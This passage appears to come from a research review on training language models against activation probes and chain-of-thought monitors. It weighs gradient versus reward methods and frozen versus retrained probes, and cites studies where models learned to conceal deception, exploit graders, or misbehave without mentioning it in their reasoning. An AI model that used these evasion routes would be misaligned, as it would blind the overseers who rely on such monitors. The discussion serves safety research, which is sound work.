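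A week or so after publishing the argument, Byrnes added a correction about a system that already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off an alarm and one that doesn't. If the system happens to try the second, the reward will make it more likely to do so again, even though no reward was used to train its beliefs. He still finds this less worrying than the case of language models, because the reward can't directly create the second plan. But his separation only limits the problem Yudkowsky described, because the reward can still select among plans the system already has.

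Commenters considered how to apply the idea to language models. One suggested gradient routing, a method that sends different training signals to different weights, so that rewards from a probe would affect only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter noted that a language model may not have such weights, and that developers may not be able to create them without making the model less capable. Byrnes's argument therefore gives little support to feature rewards in existing models.

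Another comment gave an example in which training favours readability. Researchers can leave a model's weights unchanged and have an automated process rewrite its prompt until the model scores well. The process tends to produce clear instructions because the model has to understand them, and people can read the final prompt to see what the training taught and delete anything harmful. This works only while the prompt stays in language that people understand as well as the model does.

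### Gradients through the probe, or only a reward

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different training methods as one. The most direct method adds the probe's score to the loss as a penalty, so the gradient passes through the probe. Training can then lower the score by changing the behaviour, or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detects the behaviour while the model writes the same text. McGrath acknowledges that naive versions of this method make the probe ineffective.

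With a reward, the probe's score is only a number attached to a finished response:

change in weights ∝ (reward − average reward) × gradient of log p(response)

Suppose a model writes two responses and the probe flags only the second, so the first gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 0. Training compares each reward with the average, 0.5, and makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. It doesn't calculate how the activations behind the second response would have to change to avoid being flagged. As the Aether review explains, the reward therefore puts no direct pressure on the activations. There is still indirect pressure, because any response that the probe doesn't flag becomes more likely, regardless of why it wasn't flagged.

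Goodfire's frozen copy reduces this indirect pressure further, because an accidental change in the trained model's own activations can't earn a reward. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the probe. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the probes simple and requiring replies to be readable and specific.

One commenter on Nanda's post guessed that using a probe's score as a reward is less safe than sending gradients through the probe. The commenter argued that gradients may teach a model to defeat only that probe, while rewards may lead it to a more general solution that defeats other probes as well. A reply pointed out that the reward models used in ordinary post-training are often language models with a simple classifier on the last layer, much like a probe, and that training with them had apparently not harmed interpretability much. This comparison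 best fits the frozen-copy method, since a reward model usually scores text from its own activations and not those of the model being trained. Nanda thought experiments should settle the matter.

### Frozen or retrained probes

Developers can leave a probe unchanged throughout training or retrain it regularly on the model's new activations. They might retrain it because an old probe may no longer read the changed model accurately, but Nanda thinks retraining is more dangerous. A model trained against a frozen probe only has to evade that probe, and researchers can probably train a new one afterwards to detect the concept. If they retrain the probe every 100 steps, the only lasting way for the model to evade every version is to stop representing the concept in any form a probe can read.

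A commenter challenged this by distinguishing three possible outcomes: the model changes its behaviour as intended, it changes its activations in a way that a new probe can still read, or it changes them so that no new probe works. The commenter argued that if the second outcome has happened once, it will probably happen again, so retraining the probe is no riskier than using the original one. Nanda replied that the risk changes with repetition, because each new probe adds pressure on the model to become unreadable to any probe.

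Nanda's reply seems right when a probe's score is part of the loss, but it is less clear that it applies when the score is used as a reward. The Aether review mentions an experiment in which retraining the probes during reinforcement learning made little difference to how honest the models became, and it suggests periodic retraining as a possible safeguard. The two sides may therefore be describing different methods.

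The same commenter also proposed recomputing the probe at every step from examples of honest and deceptive text, and passing the gradient through that computation too. If the model moved the relevant activations, the probe would move with them, so the model couldn't evade the probe that way. The weakness, acknowledged in a version of the proposal under Byrnes's post, is that the model might represent the difference between honest and deceptive text in a way that a simple probe can't express.

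### Whether honesty is the easier solution

Nanda's most useful point may be that training usually takes the easiest route to a better score, so a probe can work without resisting every form of evasion, as long as evading it is harder to learn than behaving honestly. He cites his own work on concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted concepts from the activations during training, as some evidence that this can succeed.

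This gives a plausible explanation for Goodfire's results. When the probes flag a claim, Gemma can get a reasonable reward by withdrawing it, which it learned to do within 60 steps. Misleading the probes would be harder and earn little more. The Aether review contrasts this with an experiment by Gupta and Jenner that rewarded models for the very behaviour the probes were supposed to detect. No honest response could earn that reward, and some of the probes failed.

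Most of the cases that worry critics lie between these two. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) found that training against a deception detector sometimes produced honest models and sometimes produced models that concealed their deception. *Steering RL Training*, which the Aether review also cites, gave models coding problems and access to the function that graded their solutions. A penalty based on a probe with about 80 per cent accuracy stopped the models from exploiting the grader, and worked better than a monitor with 90 per cent accuracy, but a minority of runs showed signs of evasion.

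To predict the outcome, developers therefore need to know how hard the honest solution is for the model to find, as well as how accurate the detector is. A model that can't solve a programming problem honestly can pass the tests only by cheating. The difficulty of the honest solution will be least certain on tasks at the edge of the model's ability, which are also the tasks where people are least able to check the answer themselves.

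### Grading the chain of thought

The same argument applies to monitors that read a model's written reasoning, where the evidence for caution is older. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for reasoning that a monitor had flagged led the model to misbehave without mentioning this in what it wrote. This happened even though the monitor affected only the reward, so avoiding a direct gradient doesn't make a method safe.

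*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that probes are better for training than chain-of-thought monitors. Researchers can hold back probes that read other layers or were trained on different data, and can train new ones afterwards. But if a computation disappears from the written reasoning, no monitor that reads the text will find it. People also rely on the chain of thought directly, while nobody reads raw activations. The reviewer admits that rewarding a probe's score also changes the text, so the two kinds of monitoring may not be fully independent.

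OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased. Hiding the reasoning from graders therefore wasn't enough to preserve monitorability in that model. One possible reason is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding certain answers can change how the model reasons even if no grader sees the reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues suggested that Astra's greater opaque serial depth might have contributed.

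According to the commenter who raised the burden of proof with Nanda, company practice has been less consistent than this rule suggests. The commenter wrote that Anthropic originally trained against the chain of thought, and that OpenAI still puts some pressure on it through deliberative alignment, a method that teaches models to reason about written safety rules. The commenter added that OpenAI had not shown that this avoids concealment. These are a critic's claims, not the companies' own accounts, but they show why a rule about graders is incomplete. A developer can keep every grader from reading the chain of thought in reinforcement learning and still shape it at another stage, for example by fine-tuning the model on examples of approved reasoning.
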